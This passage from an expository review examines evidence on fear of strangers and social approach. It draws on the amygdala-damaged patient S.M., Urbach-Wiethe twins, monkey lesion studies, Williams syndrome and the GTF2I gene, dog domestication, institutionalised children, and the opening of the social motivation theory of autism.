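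At Halloween, the researchers took S.M. to a haunted house in a former sanatorium, along with five women she did not know. She led the group down the dark corridors and laughed at the actors dressed as monsters, who made the other women scream. She frightened one of the actors by poking the monster's head. Her fear rating stayed at 0, but she said she felt as excited as she would on a rollercoaster. She also watched ten clips from frightening films and felt little or no fear, but said that most people would probably be scared. Films meant to cause disgust, sadness or happiness had their usual effect on her.

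The results outside the laboratory were similar. For three months, S.M. carried a small computer that asked her at random times to rate 50 emotion words, and she answered 156 times. She always gave the lowest possible rating to six words: afraid, nervous, scared, fearful, guilty and ashamed. Feinstein's team concluded that her emotional deficit is largely specific to fear, but guilt and shame are not kinds of fear, and both matter a great deal in social life. This is hard to interpret because no healthy people kept the same diary, and an ordinary person might also go three months without admitting to shame.

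People have threatened S.M. with a knife and with a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being angry and upset on these occasions, but not afraid. She has trouble noticing threats and learning to avoid them, which has probably exposed her to more of them. In earlier laboratory tests, she barely learned to fear a harmless signal that came before something unpleasant. She has been the victim of many crimes but has never been convicted of one, so a lack of fear is not enough to make someone prey on others.

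S.M.'s case cannot show whether fear of strangers is a separate instinct, because she lacks both that fear and the fear of snakes. Losing one mechanism that triggers fear of any outside threat would explain her behaviour just as well as losing two separate ones at once.

### Why S.M. does not see fear in a face

By the early 2000s, S.M.'s trouble with fearful faces had two possible explanations. She might no longer know what fear looks like, or she might still know but fail to take in the part of the face that shows it. *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005), by Adolphs, Frédéric Gosselin and colleagues, tested both with a method called "bubbles".

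In this method, a computer covers a photograph of a face except for small, soft-edged windows in random places, which might show part of an eyebrow, the corner of the mouth and a patch of cheek. The viewer says which emotion the face shows. The windows change places on each trial, and after many trials the researchers calculate which parts of the face, when visible, make a correct answer more likely. If people do much better when a window falls on the eyes, they must be using the eyes to decide.

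S.M. did not make normal use of information from the eyes. When the researchers tracked her gaze, they found that this was because she did not spontaneously look at the eyes in any face. This impaired her recognition of fear most, because fear widens the eyes and healthy people rely on them more to recognise fear than any other emotion in the test. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fearful faces became entirely normal.

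This recovery is the main evidence that S.M. had not lost her knowledge of fear. If her brain could no longer connect wide eyes with fear, looking at them would not have helped. The amygdala damage seems instead to have removed whatever normally draws a person's gaze to the eyes.

Five years later, Kennedy and Adolphs (2010), in *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention*, investigated how this works. They tracked the gaze of S.M. and five healthy women as they looked at 50 photographs of smiling faces. The eye region took up 22 per cent of each face. S.M. looked at it 26 per cent of the time, about what random looking would produce, compared with 64 per cent for the healthy women. The difference was largest at the first look, which landed on the eyes in 15 per cent of trials for S.M. and 74 per cent for the others. Her later looks were closer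 to normal.

The researchers then hid each face except for a small patch wherever the viewer was looking, so that viewers had to explore it one patch at a time. S.M.'s first look now landed on the eyes 60 per cent of the time, as often as the healthy women's did. She had no aversion to eyes, and she evidently knew to look for them.

Kennedy and Adolphs explained this by distinguishing two kinds of attention. In bottom-up attention, something in view captures the gaze automatically, as a flash of light does. In top-down attention, people look where they expect to find something useful. When a whole face is visible, its eyes normally capture the viewer's gaze, and this depends on the amygdala. When most of the face is hidden, nothing is visible to capture the gaze, so everyone has to search deliberately, which S.M. can do. Her knowledge that eyes matter must therefore be stored outside the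 amygdala, and she may have learned it before the damage.

Attention probably does not explain all of S.M.'s difficulty, though. If her only problem were not looking at eyes, she should do well when a photograph shows nothing else. In *Impaired Recognition of Social Emotions following Amygdala Damage* (2002), Adolphs, Baron-Cohen and Tranel asked people to match faces, or just the eyes, to words for emotions. S.M., another patient with damage to both amygdalae, and 30 people with damage to one all had particular difficulty with arrogance, guilt, admiration and flirtatiousness, even when they saw only the eyes. The test covered only four social emotions, and the second patient had extensive damage elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that the amygdala also helps people interpret what they see in the eyes, at least for emotions subtler than fear.

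### Panic without an amygdala

The parts of S.M.'s brain that recognise a snake are intact, and so are the parts of the brainstem and hypothalamus that produce a racing heart and the urge to escape. Feinstein's team thought that the amygdala connects the two, so a threat that S.M. sees or hears cannot set off the reaction. In 2011, they predicted that a threat from inside the body, which they had not yet tested, might reach the brainstem by another route and frighten her.

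*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) reports that S.M. and two other patients, identical twins with the same disease, had panic attacks when they breathed air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), the patients gasped, tried to tear off their masks and said the feeling was completely new to them. John Wemmie, a senior member of the team, had earlier found that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide in mice, and he had expected the patients not to panic.

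Of 12 healthy people who inhaled the same mixture, only three panicked. The British Psychological Society notes in its digest of the study that, unlike these three, the patients showed no sign of anxiety as they watched the researchers prepare the equipment. This fits the team's account, since the sight of a gas mask is an outside warning, while suffocation is felt inside the body.

The researchers later gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound and can cause breathlessness. *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* reports that the drug made both twins anxious and gave one a full panic attack, so carbon dioxide is not the only thing that can cause panic in people without a working amygdala.

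### Barrett's objection

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that S.M.'s case ended up refuting the idea, held by many scientists for decades, that the amygdala is the brain's fear centre, though the case had seemed to confirm it. In the Martinos Center's *'It's All in the Eyes'*, she says that "the amygdala is not necessary to experience or perceive fear". She thinks it signals that something threatening, rewarding or merely new is worth learning about because it bears on the body's future needs. This would mean that S.M.'s trouble with faces is caused by widened eyes, and she does also have trouble with other emotions that widen the eyes, though only in some contexts.

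Several results support her. The panic attacks show that people can feel intense fear without an amygdala. *Spared ability to recognise fear from static and moving whole-body cues* reports that S.M., who is so poor at recognising fear in faces, can recognise it from how a person stands or moves. *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion* reports that the twins can tell a frightened voice from a neutral one. If the amygdala were needed to understand fear in others, the patients should have failed these tests as well.

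But Barrett's objection does not so easily explain the snakes and the haunted house. S.M. had no need to read anyone's eyes in the pet shop, where an employee repeatedly told her that the larger snakes could bite. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* found that the twins were also less cautious than 17 healthy women when weighing a possible reward against a threat. A failure to learn from danger could explain some of this, and it fits S.M.'s habit of returning to dangerous situations, but it does not explain why she felt almost no fear and still asked to touch a snake when she had just heard that it could bite.

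The disagreement is partly about what "necessary for fear" means. Barrett is right that the amygdala does not itself produce fear, since people without one can panic. The Iowa studies support a more limited claim, that fear of something seen or heard usually depends on the amygdala. Both claims can be true, but only the second matters much for social instincts, because threats from other people nearly always come from outside the body.

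### Patients with the same disease and different outcomes

The identical twins A.M. and B.G. show how uncertain it is to generalise from S.M. *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets in an individual* reports that calcium deposits have destroyed nearly all of B.G.'s amygdalae, including the whole basolateral part, which receives most of the sensory input. A.M.'s damage is almost the same, and the sisters share their genes and grew up together, so one would expect them to have similar difficulties.

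Benjamin Becker and colleagues (2012) found different effects in two patients with amygdala damage, B.G. and A.M. B.G. had trouble recognising fearful faces and had a smaller social network than most people. A.M. recognised fear normally, had a social network of normal size and, like healthy people, startled more strongly when looking at frightening scenes. When A.M. looked at fearful faces in a brain scanner, parts of her premotor and parietal cortex responded more strongly than usual. Becker's team suggested that these regions were partly compensating for the damaged amygdala. S.M.'s brain may also have adjusted in its own way. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) tested the gambling choices of two patients with Urbach-Wiethe disease and suggested that the disease may have effects beyond the loss of the amygdala.

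The effects also depend on how much of the amygdala is damaged. Jack van Honk and colleagues study a group of patients in South Africa whose disease has damaged only the basolateral part on both sides. The central and medial parts, which have strong connections to the brainstem and hypothalamus, still work. In 2012, the group reported that five of these patients were in some ways the opposite of S.M.: they looked longer than healthy people at the eyes of frightened faces and recognised fear better. The researchers concluded that the basolateral part normally restrains the rest of the amygdala's response to threat. If so, different kinds of amygdala damage can have opposite effects, and a lack of fear may require the loss of the central part as well.

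Van Honk's group (2013) also had some of these patients play a trust game. One player receives some money and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much, if any, to return. The patients sent nearly twice as much as healthy players, even though they did not expect to get more back, did not see other people as more trustworthy, and took no unusual risks in games without another person. The researchers suggested that the patients were worse at adjusting their behaviour to what they stood to gain.

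Basolateral damage does not seem to make people more generous in general. Tobias Kalenscher, van Honk and colleagues (2025) had patients divide money with people at different social distances, from those closest to them to strangers, when the patients had nothing to gain by giving. Nearly everyone gives less as the other person becomes more distant, a pattern called social discounting. *The Amygdala and Politics*, a 2026 review, reports that the patients were less generous than healthy people and that their generosity fell more steeply with distance.

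These two results may be compatible, even though the same kind of damage made people give strangers more in one game and less in another. A transfer in the trust game may bring a return, while dividing money does not. A person who found it hard to weigh a choice's consequences for themselves and for others might therefore depart from normal behaviour in either direction, depending on the game. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known and rests on a handful of patients from a small community. The safer conclusion is that the basolateral amygdala adjusts generosity to the circumstances, and that neither kindness nor selfishness is located there.

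### What remains

S.M. and the other patients keep most of their social abilities. They talk normally, form relationships and understand what other people think. Robert Spunt and colleagues (2015) tested two patients with damage to both amygdalae on stories about false beliefs, such as one in which a character looks for an object where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it. The patients answered as accurately as other people and showed the same cortical responses as 480 healthy adults.

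Losing the amygdala can impair subtler social judgments. Two other patients, D.R. and S.E., who lost both amygdalae as adults, had trouble noticing when a story character said something tactless and judging people's feelings from photographs of their eyes. Recognizing a tactless remark requires a sense of how the listener would feel as well as what each person knew. So the amygdala seems to contribute more to judging feelings than to reasoning about beliefs.

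Losing the amygdala does not seem to be enough to cause autism. Some researchers had proposed that a faulty amygdala causes the social difficulties of autism, partly because S.M. and many autistic people look less at eyes. If this were the whole explanation, people without a working amygdala should show something like autism. Paul and colleagues gave S.M. and another woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, A.P., the standard assessment, in which a trained examiner talks with a person and scores signs of autism. A total of 7 points for communication and social interaction indicates an autism spectrum disorder. S.M. scored 3 and A.P. scored 0, and neither had repetitive behaviour or narrow interests.

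S.M. was socially unusual in a different way. She joked with the examiner, whom she had never met, as if they were old friends, and often touched her. Her daily life is more isolated than A.P.'s. Other children bullied her at school, and she has not been able to keep a job, while A.P. is a teacher. The examiner also judged S.M.'s eye contact to be typical, although eye-tracking had found that she looks mostly at the mouth in conversation. A skilled observer could evidently miss this difference, which had suggested a link with autism.

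The study involved only two people, and A.P. still has about half of each amygdala. A bigger problem is that signs of autism appear within the first three years of life, but the damage in these women probably began at around ten. Their cases are good evidence that losing the amygdala in later childhood does not cause autism. But autism could still result from an amygdala that works abnormally from birth or, as Paul and colleagues suspect, from problems in its connections with other regions.

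### Monkeys that lost the amygdala early or late

In monkeys, researchers can control when the damage occurs. The first experiments, in the 1950s, surgically removed the amygdala and some of the tissue around it, and high-ranking monkeys fell to the bottom of their groups. Later teams injected toxins that kill the amygdala's neurons but leave other tissue mostly intact, and found milder effects. *Neural mechanisms of social dominance* notes that adult macaques with this damage approached unfamiliar monkeys sooner than normal ones did. Healthy monkeys approached and groomed them more than usual in pairs, but not in groups of four, where their companions tended to avoid them slightly. Like S.M., these adults were still capable of the full range of social behavior, but often used it in the wrong circumstances.

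Macaques that lost the amygdala soon after birth reacted differently. They were less afraid than usual of new objects, as S.M. is, but more afraid of other monkeys. This is the strongest reason to think that fear of others and fear of things are partly separate, because the same injury reduced one and increased the other. The amygdala also cannot be the only source of social fear, since these monkeys feared each other without one.

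However, learning might have contributed to the monkeys' social fear. An infant that cannot tell which signals from other monkeys are friendly might learn to fear them all. The monkeys' behaviour also changed as they grew up, and the experiments used few animals. No researcher has been able to follow a human infant with equally precise damage, so it is unknown whether S.M. would have been so relaxed with strangers if she had lost her amygdalae in her first weeks.

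## Do people with Williams syndrome approach strangers from less fear or more reward?

Unlike S.M., who fears neither strangers nor snakes, people with Williams syndrome approach strangers unusually readily but are more anxious than most people about other things, so studying them is more informative about whether fear of strangers is separate from other fears. Most researchers accept that the gene deletion behind the syndrome makes people friendlier towards strangers, but disagree about whether it does so by reducing fear, making company more rewarding, or weakening the ability to hold back.

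### Friendly, anxious and often isolated

People with Williams syndrome usually have stronger language than non-verbal skills, according to Järvinen and Bellugi's *What does Williams syndrome reveal about the determinants of social behavior?* (2013). People with the syndrome are keen to start conversations, but many have trouble keeping one going or making friends. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome*, a 2022 study, links these difficulties partly to a reliance on stock phrases. *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* reports that social anxiety is rare among people with the syndrome, yet many are socially isolated.

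People with Williams syndrome often have other anxieties severe enough for a diagnosis, including phobias of particular things and dread of future events. Parents tend to worry instead that their child will trust someone who means harm.

The lack of friends among people with Williams syndrome shows that a strong desire for social contact does little to build friendships without the skills that normally develop alongside it. A child who talks to everyone gets plenty of practice, but it may not help much if the child misses the signs that a listener wants to stop talking.

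### Why approach alone cannot decide

Suppose a person's urge to approach someone equals the reward they expect from contact minus the threat they feel, and they walk over if the result is above zero. If a typical adult looking at a stranger expects a reward of 2 and feels a threat of 3, the urge is −1 and the adult keeps away.

Changing either number can reverse this. If the threat falls to 1, the result is 2 − 1 = 1. If the reward rises to 4, the result is 4 − 3 = 1. In both cases, an observer would see a person walk up to a stranger. Weak inhibition could also produce this behavior without changing either number. Perhaps it takes some self-control to hold back when the result is mildly negative, and a person with little of it approaches whenever the result is above −2.

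The accounts come apart when the other person changes. Here, a menacing stranger doubles the threat and an old friend removes it.

| Person | Ordinary stranger | Menacing stranger | Old friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Less fear | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| More reward | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Weak inhibition | −1, but approaches | −4, keeps away | 2 − 0 = 2 |

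When faced with menace, the person with less fear is undecided, at 0, and the person with more reward keeps away, at −2. Both are still more willing to approach than the typical adult, at −4, so both accounts predict that people with Williams syndrome will like untrustworthy faces more than other people do. A test that can separate the accounts is how far menace lowers a person's willingness to approach, which is 1 point in the person with less fear and 3 points in everyone else. The old friend provides another test, because only the reward account predicts unusual enthusiasm for people who pose no threat.

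These numbers are invented, and the test assumes that a weak fear system reacts weakly to every increase in danger. That is the natural way to understand reduced fear, but few experiments check it. If a scowl added 3 points of threat for everybody, rather than doubling what they already felt, the less fearful person and the more rewarded person would both end up at −2, and the test could not distinguish them.

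### What the amygdala does

In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned people's brains while they matched pictures of threatening faces and threatening scenes. In people with Williams syndrome, the amygdala responded less to the faces and more to the scenes than it did in matched healthy people. This is what one would expect if the deletion reduced fear of people and increased fear of other things. The participants with the syndrome had normal IQs, which makes them unrepresentative but also makes it unlikely that they misunderstood the task.

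The design had a flaw, however, because matching the faces was harder than matching the scenes. In *Abnormalities in neural processing of emotional stimuli in Williams syndrome*, Muñoz, Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2010) gave the same participants a more demanding task with the same scenes. The amygdala still responded too strongly, so difficulty does not explain the reaction to scenes. The new task provides less evidence about the weak reaction to faces, but *Amygdala response to faces parallels social behavior in Williams syndrome* independently found that the amygdala did not respond normally to faces in people with the syndrome, although the visual areas of their cortex responded much as a comparison group's did.

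This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in macaques that lost the amygdala soon after birth, which feared objects less and other monkeys more. Together, the two patterns suggest that fear of objects and social fear have separate mechanisms. The comparison is loose because it sets a lesion in monkeys against a genetic deletion in humans, but it is better evidence than S.M.'s case can provide.

If a weak response to threatening faces causes the friendliness, the response should be weakest in the friendliest people. Haas, Hoeft and colleagues tested this in 12 adults with Williams syndrome (*Individual differences in social behavior predict amygdala response to fearful facial expressions*, 2010). Parents rated how readily each person approached strangers and people in general, and how emotional and empathic they were. In the scanner, the participants saw fearful, happy, neutral and scrambled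 faces and pressed a button to show whether each was male, female or scrambled, so they did not have to think about the expressions.

The researchers used each rating to test a different idea. A general drive towards people should show up in the response to all faces, emotional sociability in the response to emotional faces, and fearlessness in the response to fearful faces. Only the prediction about fearlessness held. People who approached strangers more had a smaller difference between the left amygdala's responses to fearful and neutral faces, with a correlation of −0.89. The link remained after correcting for age, sex and handedness.

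The result supports the fear account, but less strongly than the correlation suggests. The correlation comes from the single point in the amygdala where it was strongest, which inflates it. The study also had no healthy comparison group. Its negative results are weak evidence because, with 12 people, a large effect could easily have gone undetected. Emotional sociability accounted for about half of the variation in the left amygdala's response to emotional faces, but the link was not statistically significant.

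Jennifer Blackford and colleagues tested whether these responses are specific to Williams syndrome by comparing people who have it with two groups who don't, one high in non-social fear and the other highly sociable. Vanderbilt University's *Focus of fear in Williams syndrome* reports that the amygdala responded more to frightening non-social pictures, such as spiders, in the Williams group than in the fearful group. But the Williams group's response to frightening social pictures was about what their sociability would predict. A weak amygdala response to frightening social pictures may therefore go with being very sociable, whatever the reason for the sociability. It could even result from decades of treating strangers as friends.

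### Choosing whom to approach

Several studies have asked people with Williams syndrome to rate photographs of strangers. *Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* reports that they judge unfamiliar faces more approachable than other people their age do, and more often choose to approach faces that look untrustworthy. As the table shows, these findings are consistent with both less fear and more reward. Comparing people of the same age also doesn't account for mental age, since a typical seven-year-old might make the same choices as an adult with an IQ of 55.

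Studies disagree about ratings of particular expressions. Haas and colleagues cite one in which people with Williams syndrome rated happy faces as more approachable than other people did, as the reward explanation predicts, and another in which their ratings were normal for both positive and negative expressions. If the second result is right, the photographs are missing something that matters in real encounters.

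A failure to recognise anger, the most direct warning in a face that a stranger may be dangerous, does not explain why people with Williams syndrome approach strangers. Capitão, Sampaio and colleagues (2011), in *Williams syndrome hypersociability*, tested 15 people with the syndrome, aged 9 to 21, against 15 people of the same age and 15 younger children of the same mental age. The participants named the emotion in 60 photographs of faces showing happiness, sadness, fear, anger or no emotion. The Williams group did worse on negative expressions overall, but their general intellectual ability predicted their scores, and they recognised anger as well as either comparison group.

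People with Williams syndrome also notice fearful faces quickly. Most people find one fearful face in a crowd of neutral ones faster than one neutral face in a crowd of fearful ones. *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces*, a 2017 study, found the same advantage in Williams syndrome, in both button-press times and eye movements. If the syndrome does reduce social fear, it probably does so after the person has detected the threat. Similarly, S.M. can know about a threat without feeling wary of it.

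### Do people with the syndrome find company more rewarding?

Eye-tracking studies cited in *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome* found that people with the syndrome look at faces for longer than usual, whereas S.M. neglects the eyes. So although both she and people with the syndrome are relaxed with strangers, the syndrome evidently does more than weaken the amygdala. Infants and toddlers with the syndrome also spend more time looking at both strangers and their mothers. Like the old friend in the table, a mother is familiar, so missing fear cannot easily explain the extra interest in her. This is some of the best evidence that these children find people more rewarding.

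Long looks can have other causes, however. Järvinen, Dering and colleagues (2012), in *Sensitivity of the Autonomic Nervous System to Visual and Auditory Affect*, recorded heart rate and small changes in sweating while adults looked at faces and scenes. In most people, the sweating response to faces fades as more faces appear, but in the Williams group it did not. Järvinen and Bellugi suggest that faces stay novel to people with Williams syndrome, which could keep them interested in other people. But a face might also stay novel because the viewer learns slowly or finds it hard to look away.

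Other measurements of bodily arousal are inconsistent. People with Williams syndrome seem to have low arousal in general. In one experiment, video of a face did not raise it, but a live face raised it as much as it did in other people. Most brain-scanning studies use photographs, so they may underestimate how strongly the same people would react to someone standing in front of them. But the pupils of people with Williams syndrome widened less than other people's in response to negative expressions, which fits reduced fear.

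Järvinen and Bellugi describe a study that found higher than usual levels of oxytocin, a hormone that affects bonding and trust, in people with Williams syndrome, both at rest and after emotional experiences. Those with higher levels approached strangers more but coped less well socially. In healthy people, a dose of oxytocin reduces the amygdala's response to fearful faces and increases its response to happy ones. Oxytocin would therefore both lower the threat and raise the reward, so the study doesn't show which change matters.

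Researchers were slow to test reward directly. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, a 2012 review, found only two brain-imaging studies that bore on reward in Williams syndrome, and neither had reported responses to happy faces separately. However, an earlier study by Haas's group had found a heightened amygdala response to positive social pictures. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* (2023) reported that people with the syndrome learn better when the feedback comes from a person. This shows that social approval works as a reward for them, as it does for most people. To support the reward account, a study would need to show that they benefit more than other people do, and that extra attention to faces alone would not produce this larger benefit.

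### A weak brake?

Some of the behaviour resembles that of patients with frontal lobe damage, who may act on impulses they would once have resisted. People with Williams syndrome often have attention problems, and Meyer-Lindenberg's study found unusual activity in frontal regions that help regulate the amygdala. They also keep seeking company after many rejections. Weak inhibition would explain this, because a person could learn from rejection but still be unable to act on the lesson.

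Capitão and colleagues tested inhibition with a go/no-go task. Participants had to press a key as fast as they could for 90 of every 100 pictures and hold back for the other 10. Because pressing becomes a habit, people with poor control press when they should not. One version used letters, and in others participants had to hold back for happy, frightened or angry faces shown among neutral ones. The Williams group did as well as the comparison groups.

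This counts against a general failure of inhibition, though not decisively, because 15 people is a small group and a key press is very different from an impulse to hug someone. A general failure should also make people impulsive about anything tempting but frightening, yet many people with the syndrome have non-social anxiety and avoid the things they fear. A problem only with restraining approach to people would fit both findings, but it would be hard to distinguish from reduced social fear.

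The scans and the contrast between social and non-social anxiety support reduced fear more directly than the other two accounts. But reduced fear does not explain the infants' interest in their mothers or the response to happy pictures, and the deletion removes enough genes to affect more than one trait. On current evidence, people with Williams syndrome most likely find strangers both less threatening and more rewarding, with the balance differing from person to person. To test this, researchers would have to separately vary how threatening and how friendly strangers seem, and compare people with Williams syndrome with others of the same mental age. Studying infants would be even more useful. Wariness of strangers normally develops between 6 and 12 months, so an unusual attraction to people before that age could not be due to missing wariness.

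### Can one gene make a person friendly?

Most people with Williams syndrome have almost exactly the same deletion, so it is hard to tell which of the missing genes affects social behaviour. The few people with a smaller deletion offer a clue. The Transmitter's *Gene ties trust hormone to Williams syndrome and autism* describes a nine-year-old girl whom Julie Korenberg and colleagues had followed since infancy. She lacks one copy of 24 of the 25 genes usually deleted but has both copies of the other, GTF2I, which makes a protein that turns other genes up or down. She has the facial features typical of the syndrome and a heart defect, but she is shy with strangers and does not stare at people's eyes.

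The girl's case doesn't prove that losing GTF2I makes people friendly. Uta Francke, a geneticist at Stanford, objected that some people with the full deletion also have fairly normal social behaviour, so the girl might have been shy anyway. A hypersociable person who lacked only GTF2I would be convincing evidence, but at the time nobody had found one. Intelligence may also explain the difference. Lucy Osborne, a geneticist at the University of Toronto, told The Transmitter that people who keep the gene have IQs about 20 points higher on average, and a child who understands more may be shy for that reason alone.

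Some people have the opposite genetic error, an extra copy of the whole region. *Duplication of GTF2I results in separation anxiety in mice and humans* (2012) compared the two groups. According to The Transmitter's *Cognition and behavior*, 8 of 27 children with the duplication (30 per cent) had separation anxiety disorder, meaning extreme distress at being apart from a parent, compared with 9 of 214 children with the deletion (4 per cent). Mouse pups with extra copies of GTF2I also called more when researchers took them from their mothers.

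The deletion and the duplication differ most clearly in social anxiety, which the duplication increases and Williams syndrome seems to reduce. They are not quite the mirror images that people sometimes describe, with one copy making a person too friendly and three making them too anxious. Both conditions bring non-social anxiety, according to *Transcription Factor 2I Regulates Neuronal Development via TRPC3 in 7q11.23 Disorder Models*. The extra copy also increases separation anxiety, but the missing copy does not reduce it. Separation anxiety is no rarer in Williams syndrome than in the general population, at under 5 per cent in both, and mouse pups with one copy did not call less than normal pups. Separation anxiety is also a fear of losing someone familiar, which is different from a fear of strangers.

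### What mice add

Researchers can delete GTF2I in mice without removing the neighbouring genes. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, a 2017 study, found that such mice were more social than normal, but that mice with an extra copy were not less social. The Transmitter's *Researchers debut mice with links to Williams syndrome* reports that another line of mice missing the gene did not show the extra sociability. Osborne, whose group bred that line, thought that the mice's other genes and the different tests might explain the discrepancy. She also pointed out that a mouse that keeps sniffing a companion may have forgotten it. Likewise, the adults with Williams syndrome whose reactions to faces did not fade may have forgotten the faces.

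The most detailed account of what the gene does in the brain comes from a 2019 experiment. Researchers removed both copies of the gene from mice, but only in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain, which activate other neurons. These mice spent more time than normal mice in close contact with other mice, and had a stronger preference for an unfamiliar mouse over an object. They were also more anxious in open spaces. People with Williams syndrome have a similar combination of sociability and non-social anxiety.

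The researchers then found that 70 per cent of the genes that had become less active in the cortex of these mice were involved in myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds signals along nerve fibres. This was surprising because the cells that make myelin did not carry the deletion. The mice had thinner myelin and slower signals. Clemastine, a drug that restores myelin, brought their behaviour closer to normal, as did a treatment that helped nerve fibres conduct signals. Myelin was also thinner in frontal cortex examined after death from people with Williams syndrome.

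The rescue suggests that the sociability depends on how well brain regions communicate, and that it is partly reversible, at least in mice. It does not mean that poor myelin generally causes friendliness, since other disorders that damage myelin do not make people seek out strangers. The mice also had no working copy of the gene in those neurons, while people with the syndrome have one working copy in every cell and are missing one copy of each of about 25 other genes. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements*, a 2025 follow-up from the same laboratory, reports that the protein acts on the DNA that controls two important myelin genes. This strengthens the evidence for the link to myelin but not for the link to behaviour.

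GTF2I probably matters more than most of its neighbouring genes, but it is unlikely to act alone. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* (2023) reports that restoring one neighbour, Gtf2ird1, improved some of the mice's movement and sensory problems but did not change their extra sociability, which is compatible with a large role for GTF2I. However, *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective*, a 2026 review, notes that in cells grown from people with the deletion or the duplication, the dose of GTF2I explains only about 10 to 20 per cent of the changes in the activity of other genes.

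Even a perfect mouse model of Williams syndrome wouldn't show whether people with the syndrome approach strangers from less fear or more reward. A mouse that spends longer beside a stranger may be less afraid of it or enjoy it more, just as a person might.

### Friendly dogs

Dogs greet strangers with an enthusiasm that wolves lack, even wolves raised by humans. An earlier comparison of dogs from 85 breeds with 92 grey wolves found that one of the places where their DNA differed most was near the dog version of the Williams syndrome region. In 2017, Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues looked for larger changes in the region, found 89, and compared them with the animals' behaviour. According to *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, four of these changes were associated with a tendency to pay attention to people, including one in GTF2I and one in its neighbour GTF2IRD1. All four were insertions of mobile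 DNA, short sequences that copy themselves into new places.

In *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state* (2024), Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues report a possible mechanism. They link the insertions to changes in how DNA folds inside the cell, which can make nearby genes more or less active.

The overlap between the two species is remarkable, but the dog evidence is only a correlation. Dogs differ from wolves in thousands of places in their DNA, so a variant that is common in dogs will tend to go with any behaviour that is common in dogs, even if the variant doesn't cause it. The dog variants are also insertions, while Williams syndrome is caused by a deletion, so the two may not have the same effects. Domestication could have favoured animals that feared people less, animals that enjoyed them more, or both, and we can't tell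 which from the genes.

### Friendliness to strangers after institutional care

Children without the genetic deletion that causes Williams syndrome can also become indiscriminately friendly. In the 1940s and 1950s, William Goldfarb and colleagues described children raised in institutions who were "over-friendly" but could not form a deep tie with an adoptive parent. Jill Hodges and Barbara Tizard later found that some such children were still overly friendly after their IQs had recovered, according to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*. Others from similar institutions became withdrawn and unresponsive.

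Psychiatrists have usually treated this friendliness as a disorder of attachment, in which the child seeks care from anyone because no one person ever provided it. *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood* proposes instead that these children never develop wariness of strangers. Children normally become attached to a particular carer at about the same age as they become wary of strangers, and disrupting the attachment may also disrupt the wariness. This would explain why some adopted children stay indiscriminately friendly after becoming securely attached to their new parents. It would also fit the finding that the problem is more common among children who spent longer in an institution.

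In a brain-imaging study described in the same article, children saw pictures of their mother and of a stranger. In children who had grown up in families, the amygdala responded less to the stranger. In children adopted from institutions, it responded equally to both. The adopted children whose responses differed least were more indiscriminately friendly and had usually joined their families later. In Williams syndrome, by contrast, the amygdala responds too little to threatening faces in particular.

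Foster children may be friendly to strangers while watching them closely. *Early Adverse Caregiving Experiences and Preschoolers' Current Attachment Affect Brain Responses* measured electrical activity on the scalp and found that foster children, unlike other children, reacted more strongly to a stranger's face than to their mother's. They also looked and spoke more to an approaching stranger. The researchers interpreted the brain reaction as vigilance, whereas people with Williams syndrome seem to be at ease with strangers. A child with Williams syndrome might run up to a visitor because the visitor seems safe and interesting, while a foster child might do so to find out whether the visitor is safe.

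Nobody assigned children to institutions at random, so poverty, illness or the parents' genes may explain part of the difference. Still, the effect of time spent there is hard to attribute to genes alone. An infant without a regular carer has nobody familiar to compare a stranger with. If wariness develops partly through that comparison, even an innate fear of strangers depends on the infant knowing at least one person well.

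## Do autistic people lack social motivation?

Williams syndrome shows that a strong attraction to others is not enough to produce social skill. According to the social motivation theory of autism, autistic children find people less rewarding than most children do, so they spend less time on them and develop poor social skills as a result. If this is right, autism could help show what happens when the instinct to enjoy company is weaker. Autistic and non-autistic people differ on average in how much attention they pay to others, but researchers disagree sharply about whether a weaker social drive is the reason.

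### From weak interest to weak skills

For a long time, most researchers looked for the cause of autism in how autistic people think, especially in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In *The social motivation theory of autism*, Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012) shifted the emphasis to what autistic people want, calling autism an "extreme case of diminished social motivation" (quoted in *Assessment of Social Connection among Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults*).

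In this theory, most infants enjoy a smiling face, so they turn toward faces and do things that bring more smiles. Over several years, this gives them a lot of practice at following a gaze, taking turns and guessing what someone wants. An infant who gets less reward from people turns toward them less and makes less effort to keep their attention. According to *Social ‘wanting’ dysfunction in autism*, the child then misses opportunities to learn how to perceive and understand other people. By school age, the child is behind at reading expressions and beliefs, even if their capacity to learn these skills was originally intact.

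According to a theory of impaired social cognition, the child instead starts out wanting company but can't make sense of people, so encounters go badly and the child eventually withdraws.

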